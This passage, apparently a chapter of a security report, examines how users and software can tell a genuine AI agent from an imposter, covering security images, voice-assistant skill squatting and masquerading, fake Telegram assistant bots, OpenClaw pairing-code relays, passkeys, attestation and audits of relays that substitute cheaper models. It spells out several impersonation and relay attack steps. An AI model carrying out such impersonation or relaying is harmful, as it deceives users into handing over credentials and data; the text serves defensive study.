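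The effect of repeated approvals is also uncertain. Schechter and colleagues worried that people would stop heeding full-page warnings once they saw them often. An agent that asks for permission every few minutes could lead users to ignore its requests much sooner than a browser that rarely interrupts. Asking less often would probably help, but the website studies don't show how many interruptions are too many.

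Researchers could adapt the bank study to test whether people notice when an agent's security indicators are missing. They would ask people to use their own agents for ordinary errands, remove the genuine panel's identifying signs partway through, and count how many still approved a payment. As in the original study, the connection would have to stay secure while appearing insecure. A browser maker could also hide an indicator from a small share of users, as Google did with company names, and check whether those users gave the agent fewer instructions.

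## Can a secret shared with the user expose an imposter?

A picture or phrase shared only between the user and the genuine program can expose an imposter that doesn't have it. But if the real service reveals the secret to anyone who supplies a few details about the user, an imposter can fetch and display it. Even when the secret stays safe, the user has to notice that it is missing and refuse to continue.

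### Pictures from the bank

In 2005, Bank of America announced SiteKey, a login system based on secret pictures. Customers chose a picture and wrote a caption for it. At each login, the bank displayed both after the customer entered a username but before they typed the password. The bank told customers on its website that if they saw their SiteKey, they could be certain they were "at the valid Online Banking website".

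To avoid showing the picture to any stranger who typed in a customer's name, the bank stored a cookie, a small file that identifies a returning browser, on the customer's computer. A customer on a new computer had no cookie, so the bank asked a security question before displaying the picture.

Soghoian and Jakobsson (2007), in *A Deceit-Augmented Man In The Middle Attack Against Bank of America's SiteKey*, exploited this exception with a relay attack, in which an imposter passes messages between the victim and the real service:

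1. The victim opens a fake bank page and enters their name and home state.
2. The attacker's server sends these details to the real bank, which finds no cookie and replies with the customer's security question.
3. The fake page displays the question, and the victim answers it.
4. The attacker forwards the answer, and the bank sends back the picture and caption.
5. The fake page displays them. The victim recognises the picture and types the password, which the attacker uses to log in.

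The marketing chief of PassMark, which supplied the technology, had told a journalist that the cookie made such an attack impossible. The attacker succeeded without obtaining it. Challenge/Response Labs' *Why SiteKey Can't Save You* (2006) had already warned that criminals could display the correct picture, and Soghoian and Jakobsson demonstrated this with only 130 lines of code.

A customer on their usual computer might have wondered why the bank was asking a security question. The bank might also have noticed hundreds of customers' pictures going to one internet address, although an attacker could spread the requests across hijacked home computers. A more prominent picture would not have helped, because the fake page showed the correct picture.

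### Secrets that stay on the user's device

*Security Skins* (Schneier, 2005) describes the two parts of Rachna Dhamija and Doug Tygar's Dynamic Security Skins, also from 2005. The first is a special browser window for entering passwords, with a personal photograph across it. The browser holds the photograph, so an imposter can't get it by asking a server. Users need to recognise only one picture for all their accounts, whereas SiteKey required a separate one for each service.

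The photograph shows that the browser drew the password window, but not which website the browser is connected to. To help the user check the website, the browser and the server each compute an abstract pattern, called a skin, for the current login. The skins should match if both sides have authenticated each other (Galexia, 2007). The password window displays the skin the browser computed, the web page displays the server's, and the user compares them.

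A relay can't defeat this login the way it defeated SiteKey. The browser and server prove to each other that they hold matching secrets based on the password, without sending the password. An imposter can pass these messages along but learns neither the password nor the key the two sides derive. If that key also encrypts the rest of the session, the imposter can't read or alter what follows. But browsers and websites would both have to adopt the system, and users would have to compare two abstract patterns at every login.

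*Personalized Security Indicators to Detect Application Phishing Attacks in Mobile Platforms* (Marforio, Masti and colleagues, 2015) studies a simpler design for phone apps. When users install an app, they choose a photo from their gallery, and the app displays it whenever it asks for a password. The phone's operating system stops other apps from reading the stored copy. An imposter can't get the photo by relaying either, because no server will supply it.

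An imposter could still guess which photo in the gallery is the right one, or put an invisible text box over the real password box and leave the correct picture visible. Marforio and colleagues suggest that when the genuine app detects that it is no longer in the foreground, it should remove the picture.

A fake app could also ask the user to choose a picture in the first place. To prevent this, Marforio and colleagues built a setup procedure that starts with a PIN the bank sends by post. The user double-taps the home button, an attention key that opens a trusted program, and types in the PIN. The program checks with the bank that the installed app is genuine and, if so, gives the app the PIN. The user chooses a picture only after the app displays the right PIN.

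In a test of this procedure with 30 people, everyone who saw a wrong PIN stopped, but 40 percent of those who saw no PIN carried on.

### Do people refuse to log in without their picture?

In a small laboratory study, Schechter and colleagues found that 23 of 25 bank customers logged in without their picture. *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking* (Lee and Bauer, 2014) reports a larger online study of 482 people, who thought they were testing a new bank's website. Most logged in five times over at least five days to report deposits. Each time, a message told them not to enter their password if they didn't recognise their picture. At the last login, an "under maintenance" image replaced the picture, and 352 people (73 percent) entered their password anyway.

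Lee and Bauer tried twelve versions of the study. Enlarging the picture, having people click on it and having them copy a word from it made no significant difference. With a blinking picture, 57 percent entered their password when it disappeared, compared with 75 percent for an ordinary picture. This difference may have been chance, because it was the only significant one among eleven comparisons and only just reached significance. In another version, people uploaded their own blinking picture and had to click on it, and 74 percent still entered their password.

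Marforio and colleagues tested their phone design on 221 people, nearly all aged 30 or under, recruited through a university's email list. Participants used a fictitious bank's app for four tasks over a week. During the last task, the app simulated an attack by showing a fake login screen.

| Login screen during the attack | People who entered their password |
|---|---|
| Bank website, "under maintenance" in place of an ordinary picture | 30 of 40 (75%) |
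| Phone app, "under maintenance" in place of the picture | 25 of 54 (46%) |
| Phone app, picture missing | 25 of 55 (45%) |
| Phone app, wrong picture | 33 of 56 (59%) |
| Phone app that had never used pictures | 56 of 56 (100%) |

The people in the last row saw an exact copy of their usual login screen, so they had no way to notice the fake. In the three groups with pictures, the personal picture gave people a chance to notice it, and about half (82 of 165) withheld their password.

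The way the picture disappeared doesn't explain why phone users did better. Both studies used a maintenance notice, and the gap remains among only the people who saw one. Results also didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of attack on the phone app.

There is also no good evidence that phone users did better because they had chosen their pictures recently. In both studies, people had typically set up their picture only about a week earlier. Lee and Bauer also had one group log in only twice, with the picture missing the second time, and 68 percent still entered their password. That was not significantly different from the 75 percent, but the groups, with about 40 people each, were too small to rule out a modest effect. Neither study shows what happens after months of use.

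Marforio and colleagues suggest that a picture stands out more on a phone because the screen has fewer elements. The participants and their incentives also differed. Lee and Bauer's participants had to complete the study to receive the money "deposited" in their accounts, which gave them a reason to continue. Participants in the phone study were offered $20 for filling in a questionnaire at the start. Doubling the pay made no significant difference in the bank study, but the researchers didn't test paying people who refused to log in. Settling the question would require an experiment that randomly assigns people to a phone or a website.

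When Marforio and colleagues questioned the phone users who had pictures, 54 percent said they had noticed something wrong during the last login, and 36 percent of those had logged in anyway. One explained, "I thought it was a temporary bug". Others continued because they knew it was only a test, so people might be more careful with a real account.

### A mathematical model of recognition

In *User-aware provably secure protocols for browser-based mutual authentication*, Gajek, Manulis and Schwenk (2009) treated the human as a participant in a security proof. They used the term "human perceptible authentication" for a server proving its identity with something a person can recognise, such as a picture, video or sound.

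In their design, the bank's server stores the picture, but an imposter still can't get it by relaying messages. The server sends the picture only over a connection on which the browser has proved that it holds its own private key, which the imposter doesn't have. A server can therefore safely store the secret if it never releases the secret in response to answers that a user could give away. Passkeys, discussed in a later chapter, also defeat relaying by design.

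In *Formalising Human Recognition* (2014), Radke, Boyd and colleagues calculated how likely an imposter is to guess the secret. Suppose the secret is one of *n* possible pictures, and the user would accept any of *w* of them as their own (including the real one). An imposter who knows nothing about the user and makes *q* guesses succeeds with a probability of at most *qw*/*n*. With 1,000 pictures, five of which the user would accept, a single guess has at most a 1 in 200 chance of success.

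When the user picks the secret, an imposter who knows them has fewer likely choices to guess from. Radke and colleagues cite a study in which trusted acquaintances guessed 28 percent of the answers to security questions. If a device picks the secret at random, knowing the user's tastes no longer helps.

In the model, the imposter displays something from the expected set, such as another picture. The model doesn't cover a maintenance notice, which persuaded most people in Lee and Bauer's study. A proof based on this model could therefore hold even though most users would still log in for an imposter.

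### Recognising an agent by what it knows

Users may already treat an agent's memory of past conversations as a shared secret. An agent that remembers last week's plan for the kitchen is probably not a stranger's chatbot. SquareX's spoofed sidebar sent questions to a general AI model, so a question about the kitchen could have exposed it, but only if the user thought to ask.

A more capable imposter could relay the question to the user's real agent. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists sitting between a user and a legitimate agent as one way to impersonate an agent. The imposter would need to pose as the user to the agent, for example by stealing a login or using a browser extension to type into a page where the user is logged in. In *Agents of Chaos*, changing a display name and opening a new private channel was enough to do this. The real agent would then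 answer the question about the kitchen, and the imposter would display the answer, as the fake bank page displayed the customer's picture.

Agents may also reveal what they remember to people who don't pretend to be the user. *MemArena* (2026) asked two small language models 73 questions about an owner's stored information, all of which they should have refused to answer. The models disclosed 94 to 99 percent of the protected facts, even when the person asking didn't lie about who they were. Larger models may disclose less, but these results are a reason not to rely on an agent's memory as a secret.

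An imposter who has read the user's conversation history doesn't need the real agent. The lookalike extensions copied people's ChatGPT conversations. With transcripts like those, another AI model could discuss the kitchen plan convincingly, though it might miss anything the user had told the agent elsewhere.

An agent's manner is even weaker evidence. A relay passes on the real agent's words, and an imposter with old conversations could have another model imitate their style. The real agent's manner can also change, because, as *AI Identity* points out, the same model can behave differently depending on its instructions, context and past interactions. Users who relied on manner might therefore reject the real agent after an update.

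A code word does no better against a relay if the agent will say it on request. It also appears in the conversation history after its first use. A printed list of single-use words would make any word in the history useless to an imposter, as long as the agent's copy of the list stayed out of the history. A relay would still work, because the imposter could ask the real agent for the next word whenever the user asked for it.

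| Shared secret | Against a relay to the real agent | Against someone who has read the history |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of past conversations | Fails | Fails for anything in the history |
| Manner | Fails | Probably fails |
| Reusable code word | Fails | Fails once it appears in the history |
| Code words used once | Fails | Works for unused words |
| Picture held by the user's device | Works | Works if the picture isn't in the history |

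These ratings come from reasoning about the attacks, since no one seems to have tested how well users recognise their own agents in any of these ways.

The last row applies the phone design to agents. The browser or operating system would store a picture and draw it in the genuine agent panel without giving it to the agent, so a fake panel in a web page couldn't get the picture by questioning the real agent. But the picture would prove only that the right program had drawn the panel, and users would still have to notice when it was missing.

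The device could also point out when something is unfamiliar. In the interview *To combat phishing, change browser design philosophy*, Dhamija describes a study from a class she taught at Harvard, in which messages such as "you've never submitted this form before" significantly improved people's ability to detect fake websites. A browser could warn, "You have never given instructions to this assistant before", when someone starts typing into an unfamiliar panel, but it would have to recognise that a box drawn by a web page was posing as an assistant.

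## How can an agent be recognised by voice or in a chat app?

A smart speaker has no address bar or window border, and a chat app shows every account in the same kind of window. On both, people usually ask for an agent by name and trust the company that runs the service to connect them to the right one. Researchers have shown how an imposter can take the agent's place on a speaker, and criminals have reportedly set up fake assistants on Telegram. Some chat-app agents have a pairing step that can help users confirm they have found the right account, but only if they check whose account they are approving.

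### Names that sound alike

Amazon Alexa and Google Assistant have both let outside developers publish voice apps, which Amazon calls skills. A user opens one by saying its name, as in "Alexa, open Capital One". Amazon's servers turn the recording into text, choose a skill and pass the text to the developer's own server. Alexa automatically enables a skill when someone asks for it, so the user doesn't have to install anything first (*SkillFence*, 2022). An imposter therefore only has to publish a skill that Alexa will choose by mistake.

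In skill squatting, the attacker picks a name that Alexa is likely to hear when someone asks for a different skill. Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, measured which words Alexa misheard. They sent it 11,460 recordings of single words spoken by 60 Americans, 50 times each. Alexa transcribed 68.9 percent correctly. It misheard 24 of the 188 words tested more than half the time, and it usually made the same error for a given word. For example, it tended to hear "coal" as "call".

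The researchers then built pairs of skills with names that Alexa confused. They chose the names using half the speakers and tested them on the other half. In 25 of the 27 pairs, a request for one skill opened its lookalike at least once. "Call" replaced "Coal" every time, "Maine" replaced "Main" in 3 percent of attempts, and "Boyle" never replaced "Boil". Some confusions mostly affected people of one gender or from one part of the United States, which would let an attacker choose victims by accent.

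Kumar and colleagues tested the attack only in Amazon's developer environment, so it might have worked differently in the public store. They found 381 pairs of skills with confusable names in the store. One user of "Phish Geek", a skill about the rock band Phish, complained of hearing facts about fish. The researchers had no clear evidence that anyone had chosen these names to deceive people.

### "Sleep sounds, please"

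*Dangerous Skills* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2019) found that an attacker could also exploit users' habit of saying "please". Alexa opened the skill whose name matched the longest part of the request, so "open Capital One please" could open a skill named "Capital One Please". When the researchers added "please" to the names of ten Alexa skills, the imposter opened all ten times. The trick failed on Google Assistant until they spelled the word "plese".

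They also published four skills in the Alexa store with names close to "sleep sounds", the spoken name of a popular skill. For comparison, they published a fifth skill with a distinctive name. The table shows three weeks of use.

| Spoken name | Users | Unrecognised requests per user | Sessions abandoned immediately, per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| sleep sounds please | 325 | 1.11 | 0.61 |
| soothing sleep sounds | 294 | 1.28 | 0.73 |
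| the sleep sounds | 144 | 1.11 | 0.33 |
| sleep sounds | 109 | 1.59 | 0.51 |
| incredible fast sleep (comparison) | 200 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

More than a fifth of the unrecognised requests were for sounds that only the popular skill offered, so some people clearly thought they were using it. Others may have chosen the new skills deliberately, and the study can't separate the two groups. Many of those who left immediately had probably noticed that the welcome message was different. The researchers had changed it on purpose, but a criminal would have copied the original.

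### A skill that pretends to close

In voice masquerading, a skill that is already running poses as the assistant or as another skill. Zhang and colleagues found that this was possible because Alexa and Google Assistant passed nearly everything the user said to the running skill, including commands meant for the assistant. If the user asked to open their bank's skill, the running skill could answer in the bank's name. It could also pretend to close:

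1. The user says "stop". Alexa passes the word to the skill, which is supposed to end the session.
2. The skill replies "Goodbye" but keeps the session open.
3. It supplies a silent recording as the reminder that Alexa plays when the user says nothing.
4. If anyone in the room speaks, Alexa sends the skill a transcript, and the skill replies with more silence.

A skill could stay open this way for at least 102 seconds on Alexa and 264 seconds on Google Assistant, and longer if people kept talking. Alexa handled the word "exit" itself, which made it a little like a secure attention key. But in a survey of 156 people who owned Amazon or Google speakers, only 14 percent of the Alexa users said "exit" to close a skill, while 91 percent said "stop".

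The skills in the sleep sounds experiment had many chances to masquerade, though they did not do so. Of 9,582 requests, 485 were attempts to close the skill and 52 were attempts to open a different one.

A masquerading skill can also give correct answers. *Alexa versus Alexa* (2022) describes one that sent the user's words to the attacker's server, which passed them to the real Alexa service and returned the reply for the skill to read aloud. As with the spoofed browser sidebar, a user couldn't expose the imposter by asking hard questions.

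### Wake words, tones and lights

A wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google", lets the user start an exchange with a smart speaker, much as an attention key does with an operating system. But only the operating system receives an attention key, while any device within earshot can hear a wake word and answer. Even when the right assistant answers, it may then pass the conversation to a skill (an add-on voice app).

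Some speakers also contain more than one assistant. *Alexa Adds Flexibility for Multi-Voice Assistant Devices* describes a feature that lets someone start music with "Hey Sonos" and stop it with a different wake word. So the wake word a person uses may not belong to the assistant doing the task.

Google Assistant tried to signal when a skill took over by saying "Sure, here is" and the skill's name, playing a special tone, and speaking in a different accent from the skills. Zhang and colleagues recorded the announcement and tones and had a skill play them, and participants couldn't tell the difference. Sounds are therefore a weak sign of identity on any speaker that lets outside developers play recordings.

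The light on the speaker was probably harder to fake, because a skill's replies consisted of speech and sound. The light came on whenever the device was speaking or listening, so it could have shown when a skill had only pretended to close. However, 78 percent of the people surveyed did not mainly use the light to tell whether a skill had closed, and someone facing away from the speaker wouldn't see it.

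A manufacturer could wire a light to the microphone's power supply so that no software could turn the light off while the microphone was on. On a smart speaker, the light would stay on all day because the microphone has to be on to detect the wake word. The light would be more useful if the speaker also had a mute switch, because users could then confirm that the microphone was off. It would still not show who was receiving the user's words when the microphone was on.

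### What has changed with Alexa+

The experiments above tested older assistants. Amazon has since introduced Alexa+, which uses generative AI and connects to outside services through "add-ons". According to Amazon's *Alexa+ Add-ons*, users no longer have to remember a brand name. They can ask for Thai food, and Alexa+ finds a delivery service, sends it the request and completes the order.

A lookalike name is less useful to an attacker when users don't have to say the name. Masquerading may also be harder, because Alexa+ appears to manage the conversation itself and Amazon supplies templates for tasks such as booking a restaurant. Amazon says it works directly with selected partners, which could keep out some imposters.

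However, users who don't name a service may not know which company receives their address or payment details. An imposter would have to persuade the AI model, not the user, that its add-on suited the request. Microsoft found that some AI-driven browsers had downloaded the lookalike extensions by themselves, which suggests that this could work. The older experiments can't show how well Alexa+ would resist such an attempt.

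Customers on the original Alexa would keep access to all of the old skills after Alexa+ arrived, according to Amazon's *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+* (2025). Amazon's *Design the Invocation Name for Your Skill* forbids names that contain wake words or launch phrases such as "open". Those two rules would not stop a skill named "Call" from receiving requests for a similar-sounding skill named "Coal".

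### Names, numbers and badges in chat apps

In a chat app, an agent looks like any other contact. OpenClaw, a popular program for setting up such an agent, runs on the owner's computer or a rented server. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the owner can reach the same agent through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord and several other apps.

The agent needs an account in each app. On Telegram, this is a "bot", an account that a program operates. According to a guide from E2B, a service for running agents, the owner creates and names the bot by messaging an account called BotFather. The owner then gets a token, a secret string of characters that lets OpenClaw control the bot.

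| What the user sees | Who vouches for it | How an imposter can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Display name and picture | Nobody, since the account's creator chooses them | Copy them |
| Username, phone number or account number | The platform, which assigns it to one account | Register a similar username, or rely on the user not knowing the right one |
| Verification badge | The platform | Display a fake badge |
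| Pairing code | The user's own agent program | Pass on a real code from the genuine agent |

An account number is the most reliable of the first three signs, but it suits software better than people, few of whom would memorise their agent's number. OpenClaw's settings, for example, identify approved users by account number on Telegram and Discord and by phone number on WhatsApp. People can get much of the benefit by returning to an existing conversation instead of searching for the agent's name each time, because the conversation stays with the same account. Returning to the conversation doesn't help if a thief has stolen the bot's token, because the thief can then reply from the genuine account.

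Badges can be faked, like padlocks drawn inside web pages. UNN's *Scammers steal funds through fake Telegram bots* reports a warning from Ukraine's state communications security service about bots that imitated banks by copying their logos and descriptions, using similar names and displaying fake verification badges. A genuine badge could help someone find an agent run by a large company. But a bot that someone creates for their own use would probably have no badge, so a missing badge wouldn't help its owner spot an imposter.

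A convincing interface isn't evidence that an agent is genuine either. According to Telegram's documentation, bots can show buttons, replace the user's keyboard with prepared answers and open Mini Apps, which are small programs with their own design inside Telegram. An imposter can use all of these features. *Telegram Mini Apps abused in large-scale crypto scam campaign* (Gülen, 2026) describes a fraud operation that used bots and Mini Apps to impersonate brands and show victims fake cryptocurrency balances.

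### Fake assistants on Telegram

In late May 2026, Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, introduced "secretary bots" that can handle a user's correspondence. By June 5 criminals were offering fake bots that posed as assistants for managing messages, according to *«Известия»: мошенники начали создавать фальшивые сервисы и чат-боты в Telegram* (2026), the Russian radio station Говорит Москва's summary of a report in the newspaper Izvestia. The criminals wanted Telegram accounts, passwords for other services, cryptocurrency wallet data and private conversations. The company Internet-Rozysk said there were already victims, but the summary gives no number.

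In November, the Izvestia article *Спор на расправу* (Белый, 2026) reported that scammers had begun imitating Durov's AI agent before its launch. Someone who found such a bot would have had no genuine account to compare it with. Both reports come from the same newspaper, whose website receives Russian state funding, so they are weaker evidence than the case files that security companies have published on fake downloads. They contain little information about how many people the bots deceived.

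### What a pairing code proves

Pairing is mainly a way for an agent to recognise its user, but it can also help the user recognise the agent. OpenClaw's *Pairing* describes the procedure:

1. Someone who isn't on the approved list sends a message to the agent's account.
2. OpenClaw ignores the content of the message and replies with an eight-character code, which expires after an hour.
3. The owner opens OpenClaw's control page, or a terminal on the computer that runs it, and approves the request.

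If the code in the chat matches a request in OpenClaw, the owner knows that it came from their own agent. An imposter could not realistically guess a matching code. The codes leave out 0, O, 1 and I because people confuse them. If they use all the other capital letters and digits, there are 32⁸ possible codes, or about 1.1 trillion.

An imposter could still obtain a real code, though. If the owner opens a chat with a lookalike account by mistake, the imposter can message the genuine agent, receive a code and pass it to the owner. The owner sees the same code in OpenClaw and approves it, which gives the imposter's account access to the agent. If the agent has no "command owner" yet and the owner approves the code in the terminal, OpenClaw automatically gives the imposter that role, which includes the power to change settings and approve commands.

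The documented steps would allow this attack, but there are no known cases of it. The control page shows the ID of the account that asked for access, so the owner can prevent the attack by checking that the ID is their own. An owner who just copies the code from the chat into the terminal could miss that the ID is not theirs.

Setup for OpenClaw's phone app is safer because it starts in a program the owner already trusts. The owner creates a setup code on its control page and scans it with the phone. The code contains the agent's network address and a single-use token that expires after ten minutes. Because the code supplies the address, the owner doesn't have to pick the right account from a list of similar names. OpenClaw can also send the setup code through a Telegram bot, but a fake bot could send one that connects the phone to an attacker's server.

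## Can software check the agent's identity on the user's behalf?

Software can compare names, addresses and keys more reliably than people can, and it can refuse to continue when they don't match. Passkeys work this way, so a lookalike website gets nothing it can use on the real one. But each check covers only part of the control channel, and a fake program can leave the checks out. Most users also can't confirm which AI model is answering them.

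### How a passkey defeats a lookalike site

A passkey is a cryptographic login key that a phone, computer or password manager holds for one particular website or app. Virtually every modern device supports passkeys, according to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes them. The lookalike address bankofthevvest.com from the 2006 phishing study shows what a passkey adds:

1. When a customer sets up a passkey at the real bank's site, their device generates a private key and a public key. It stores the private key under the bank's domain name and sends the bank the public key.
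2. At each login, the bank sends a challenge, which is a fresh random value.
3. The browser works out which domain is asking from the page's actual address, so the page can't claim to be another site.
4. The device looks for a passkey stored under that domain. If it finds one, the customer approves the login with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The device then signs the challenge along with a record of the domain.
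5. The bank checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the domain is its own.

At bankofthevvest.com, the device finds no passkey in step 4. People may read the two v's as a w, but the browser treats them as different characters. The imposter could fetch a real challenge from the bank and pass it on, as the SiteKey attack relayed the security question, but the browser would still report the fake site's domain. If the imposter persuaded the customer to create a new passkey on the fake site, the bank would reject its signatures because it has no record of the matching public key. Engineers call this protection origin binding. The customer also has no code to read out or type in, unlike the two-factor code that SquareX's fake cryptocurrency exchange collected.

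The protection is weaker if the service still accepts a password, because whoever runs the fake site can tell users that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for the password instead.

The main limitation of passkeys for agents is that they protect only the login. A fake panel that never asks for a passkey can still collect the invoice, the user's questions and any documents they attach. Someone who logged in that morning would not expect to log in again. A fake site could also have the user create a passkey for its own domain, which would bring up a genuine fingerprint prompt and make the site look more trustworthy. Passkeys can also sign individual instructions (see the next chapter), but whoever runs a fake agent has no reason to request or check a signature.

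### Certificates and signed apps

Before a browser loads an encrypted page, it checks that the site's certificate matches the address, that a trusted certificate authority signed it, and that the server holds the matching private key. This proves that the server's operator controls the domain. It stops someone running a café's Wi-Fi network from posing as chatgpt.com, but it doesn't show whether the user chose the right domain. It also didn't protect users from "Plus 5.6", which was on chatgpt.com itself.

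Code signing does a similar job for programs. The publisher's software computes a hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs the hash. The user's operating system recomputes the hash and checks the signature. A match proves that the file is what the certificate's holder signed. But the operating system doesn't generally require a program called "Claude" to come from Anthropic, so criminals could pass off the signed Yoba malware as a genuine download.

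App stores link each app to a developer's account and can remove bad apps. Their reviewers can still miss an imposter, as they did with the "Featured" extension that copied ChatGPT conversations.

Signatures are more useful once the right app is on the device. Android, for example, normally accepts an update only if its signing key matches the installed app's, so an imposter can't replace the app with a fake update, and the user doesn't have to check anything. This protection fails if an attacker takes over the developer's account and keys.

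### Signed descriptions of agents

Agents increasingly deal with other agents, as when a user's agent asks a restaurant's agent for a table. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a set of common rules for such exchanges, each agent publishes a description called an agent card at a standard location on its website. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must give the agent's name, description, version, skills and network addresses, but details of its provider and a signature are optional.

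To check a signed card, software first puts the card's contents into a standard order and format, so that differences in spacing don't affect the result. It then fetches the public key that the signature refers to and uses it to check the signature, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. A valid signature ties the name on the card to a key.

An imposter can also generate a key, write "Claude" on a card and sign it correctly. The operator therefore has to give the software a list of signers to trust and a rule for withdrawn keys, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a software vendor's guide. If the software accepts unsigned cards, an attacker can remove a card's signature and change its text.

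Another weakness is that anyone can download a public card and present it as their own. A draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, would require an agent presenting a card to prove that it holds a private key matching a public key in the card. An imposter who had only copied the card would fail this test. The draft comes from individual contributors and is not an IETF standard.

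### The state of the standards in 2026

Passkeys have an established standard, Web Authentication. The web standards body W3C published the third version of the standard on August 25, 2026, according to a page from FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar. Standards for agents are much less developed.

NIST's concept paper by Booth and colleagues, published on February 5, 2026, is still marked as a draft. It proposed a demonstration project for businesses that would lead to a practical guide, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. Galluzzo (2026) reported in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a conference session on NIST's next steps, that the paper received more than 600 formal responses.

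On April 28, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on agent authentication and began work on agent payments, starting from designs that Google and Mastercard contributed. Its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists three aims: letting users authorise agents by methods that resist phishing, letting agents sign in without holding the user's password, and letting sellers verify that a purchase stays within the user's limits.

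These projects mostly concern how an agent proves its identity and authority to a business. That could help a shop reject an imposter, but it does little for a user typing into a fake panel, because the fake can steal the user's information without contacting a shop.

### What Apple's servers prove to an iPhone

A certificate shows who controls a server's domain, while remote attestation shows which software the server is running. Apple uses remote attestation in Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company aims to prevent anyone but the user, including its own staff, from accessing the data in a request, even while the server is processing it.

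The process works as follows, according to Apple documents that ComputerBase and ConductAtlas reproduce:

1. Apple records each release of the server software in a public log. Nobody can remove an entry without others being able to detect it.
2. Each server has a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that protects the server's keys. It checks the software as the server starts and attests to the software and its configuration.
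3. The user's device compares the attested measurements, which are hashes of the software, with the log.
4. The device encrypts the key to the user's request so that only servers with matching measurements can unlock it.

The device makes this check before it sends the request, and the user doesn't have to notice or interpret anything. A server running unlisted software can't read the request. *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) contrasts this kind of technical limit with a company's promise about how it will handle data.

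Users still have to trust the hardware. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), attestation relies on the chip maker's master keys and firmware, and on the chip not leaking secrets through side channels such as timing or power use. Apple designed the security processor, writes the server software and makes the device that checks it, so a user who distrusts Apple gains less than the cryptography might suggest. But outsiders can examine some of the system. SecurityWeek reports that Apple released the source code for checking the servers' attestations and offered rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for finding serious flaws.

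Other parts are harder for outsiders to test. Apple (2026) published an audit report on the system it uses to provision the servers, covering the year to April 2026, but a phone can't repeat the audit. In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer cites reports that the service now also runs on NVIDIA hardware in Google's data centres and asks whether the original guarantees still hold. If the reports are right, users may also have to rely on NVIDIA's security.

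Attestation also can't show that the listed software is free of bugs. It protects only people using the genuine app or operating system, because the check runs there. A fake panel could send the user's words to any server and display a message saying the check succeeded.

### When a seller substitutes another model

Attestation could also identify the AI model if the measurements covered the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran a small model on an NVIDIA chip with this kind of protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, it produced text about 3 percent more slowly, and the first word took 16 percent longer. The slowdown seems manageable, but the provider has to offer attestation and publish enough about its software for customers to check the measurements.

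Without attestation, customers can only study the answers. This problem is most pressing with relays, services that resell access to other companies' models, often at a discount or in countries where the official service isn't available. Someone who sets up their own agent with a program such as OpenClaw could connect it to a relay. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that encryption protects the connection to the relay, but the relay can then read and change the messages.

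Asking the model for its name doesn't help. When Cai and colleagues secretly instructed three other models to identify themselves as Meta's LLaMA, the models generally did so. Auditors therefore look for habits that are harder to fake:

- Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used a tool that sends specially written questions and compares the answers with those of known models.
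- Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, asked about facts so obscure that a model barely knows them. A model often repeats the same wrong answer to such a question, while other models give different ones.
- Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly asked models to choose from a short list, such as letters or colours. Each model has its own favourites.
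- Wu and colleagues selected questions that the advertised model usually gets right and cheaper models often get wrong.

| Audit | Results with known models | Real services flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Missed 5% of substitutions, with 3% false alarms | 11 of 24 model offerings from three sellers |
| Fang and colleagues | Caught all 155 substitutions by models in the same or a lower price tier, with no false alarms in 16 tests | 7 of 28 model offerings on six platforms |
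| Miao and colleagues | More than 99.5% correct for each of four models, using 250 requests | None tested |
| Wu and colleagues | Caught GPT-6 Luna replacing GPT-6 Astra completely, but only 4% of the time when it replaced a quarter of the answers | 9 of 20 relays |

These audits are cheap. An audit by Miao and colleagues cost less than five cents per model for the four models whose costs they reported. Fang and colleagues put the cost of checking GPT-6 Astra at about 67 cents, not counting the initial work of preparing the questions.

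The last column can't be used to estimate how common substitution is, because none of the auditors chose the sellers at random. A flag also doesn't always mean that a seller cheated. In four of the eleven failures that Zhang and colleagues found, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the advertised one. A seller trying to save money would be unlikely to substitute such a model, so the tool may have misidentified some of them. Two sellers' "GPT-5" is more suspicious, because it most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model.

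Wu and colleagues flagged seven of the ten low-price relays and two of the other ten, a difference that could be due to chance. They repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later and flagged six of the nine again. One relay's "GPT-6 Astra" had matched the official model in the first round. In the second, it answered a question about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature correctly on some requests, but on others it answered that the prize had not yet been awarded. The relay may have begun sending some requests to an older model.

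Four relays also returned requests to use a tool, even though the researchers had forbidden tool use. For agents, this is more worrying than a few wrong answers, because an agent that carried out every tool request it received would let the relay direct its actions. However, the tool did nothing, 24 of the 30 recorded requests came from one relay, and none appeared in the second round. The researchers couldn't tell whether the relays or the models were responsible, and they found no malicious additions in 3,332 responses about code and software setup.

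### Why answers are weaker evidence than attestation

A seller can make substitution harder to detect by doing it only some of the time. If it sends a share *π* of requests to a cheaper model, the customer sees a mixture:

P(seller) = (1 − *π*) × P(advertised) + *π* × P(substitute)

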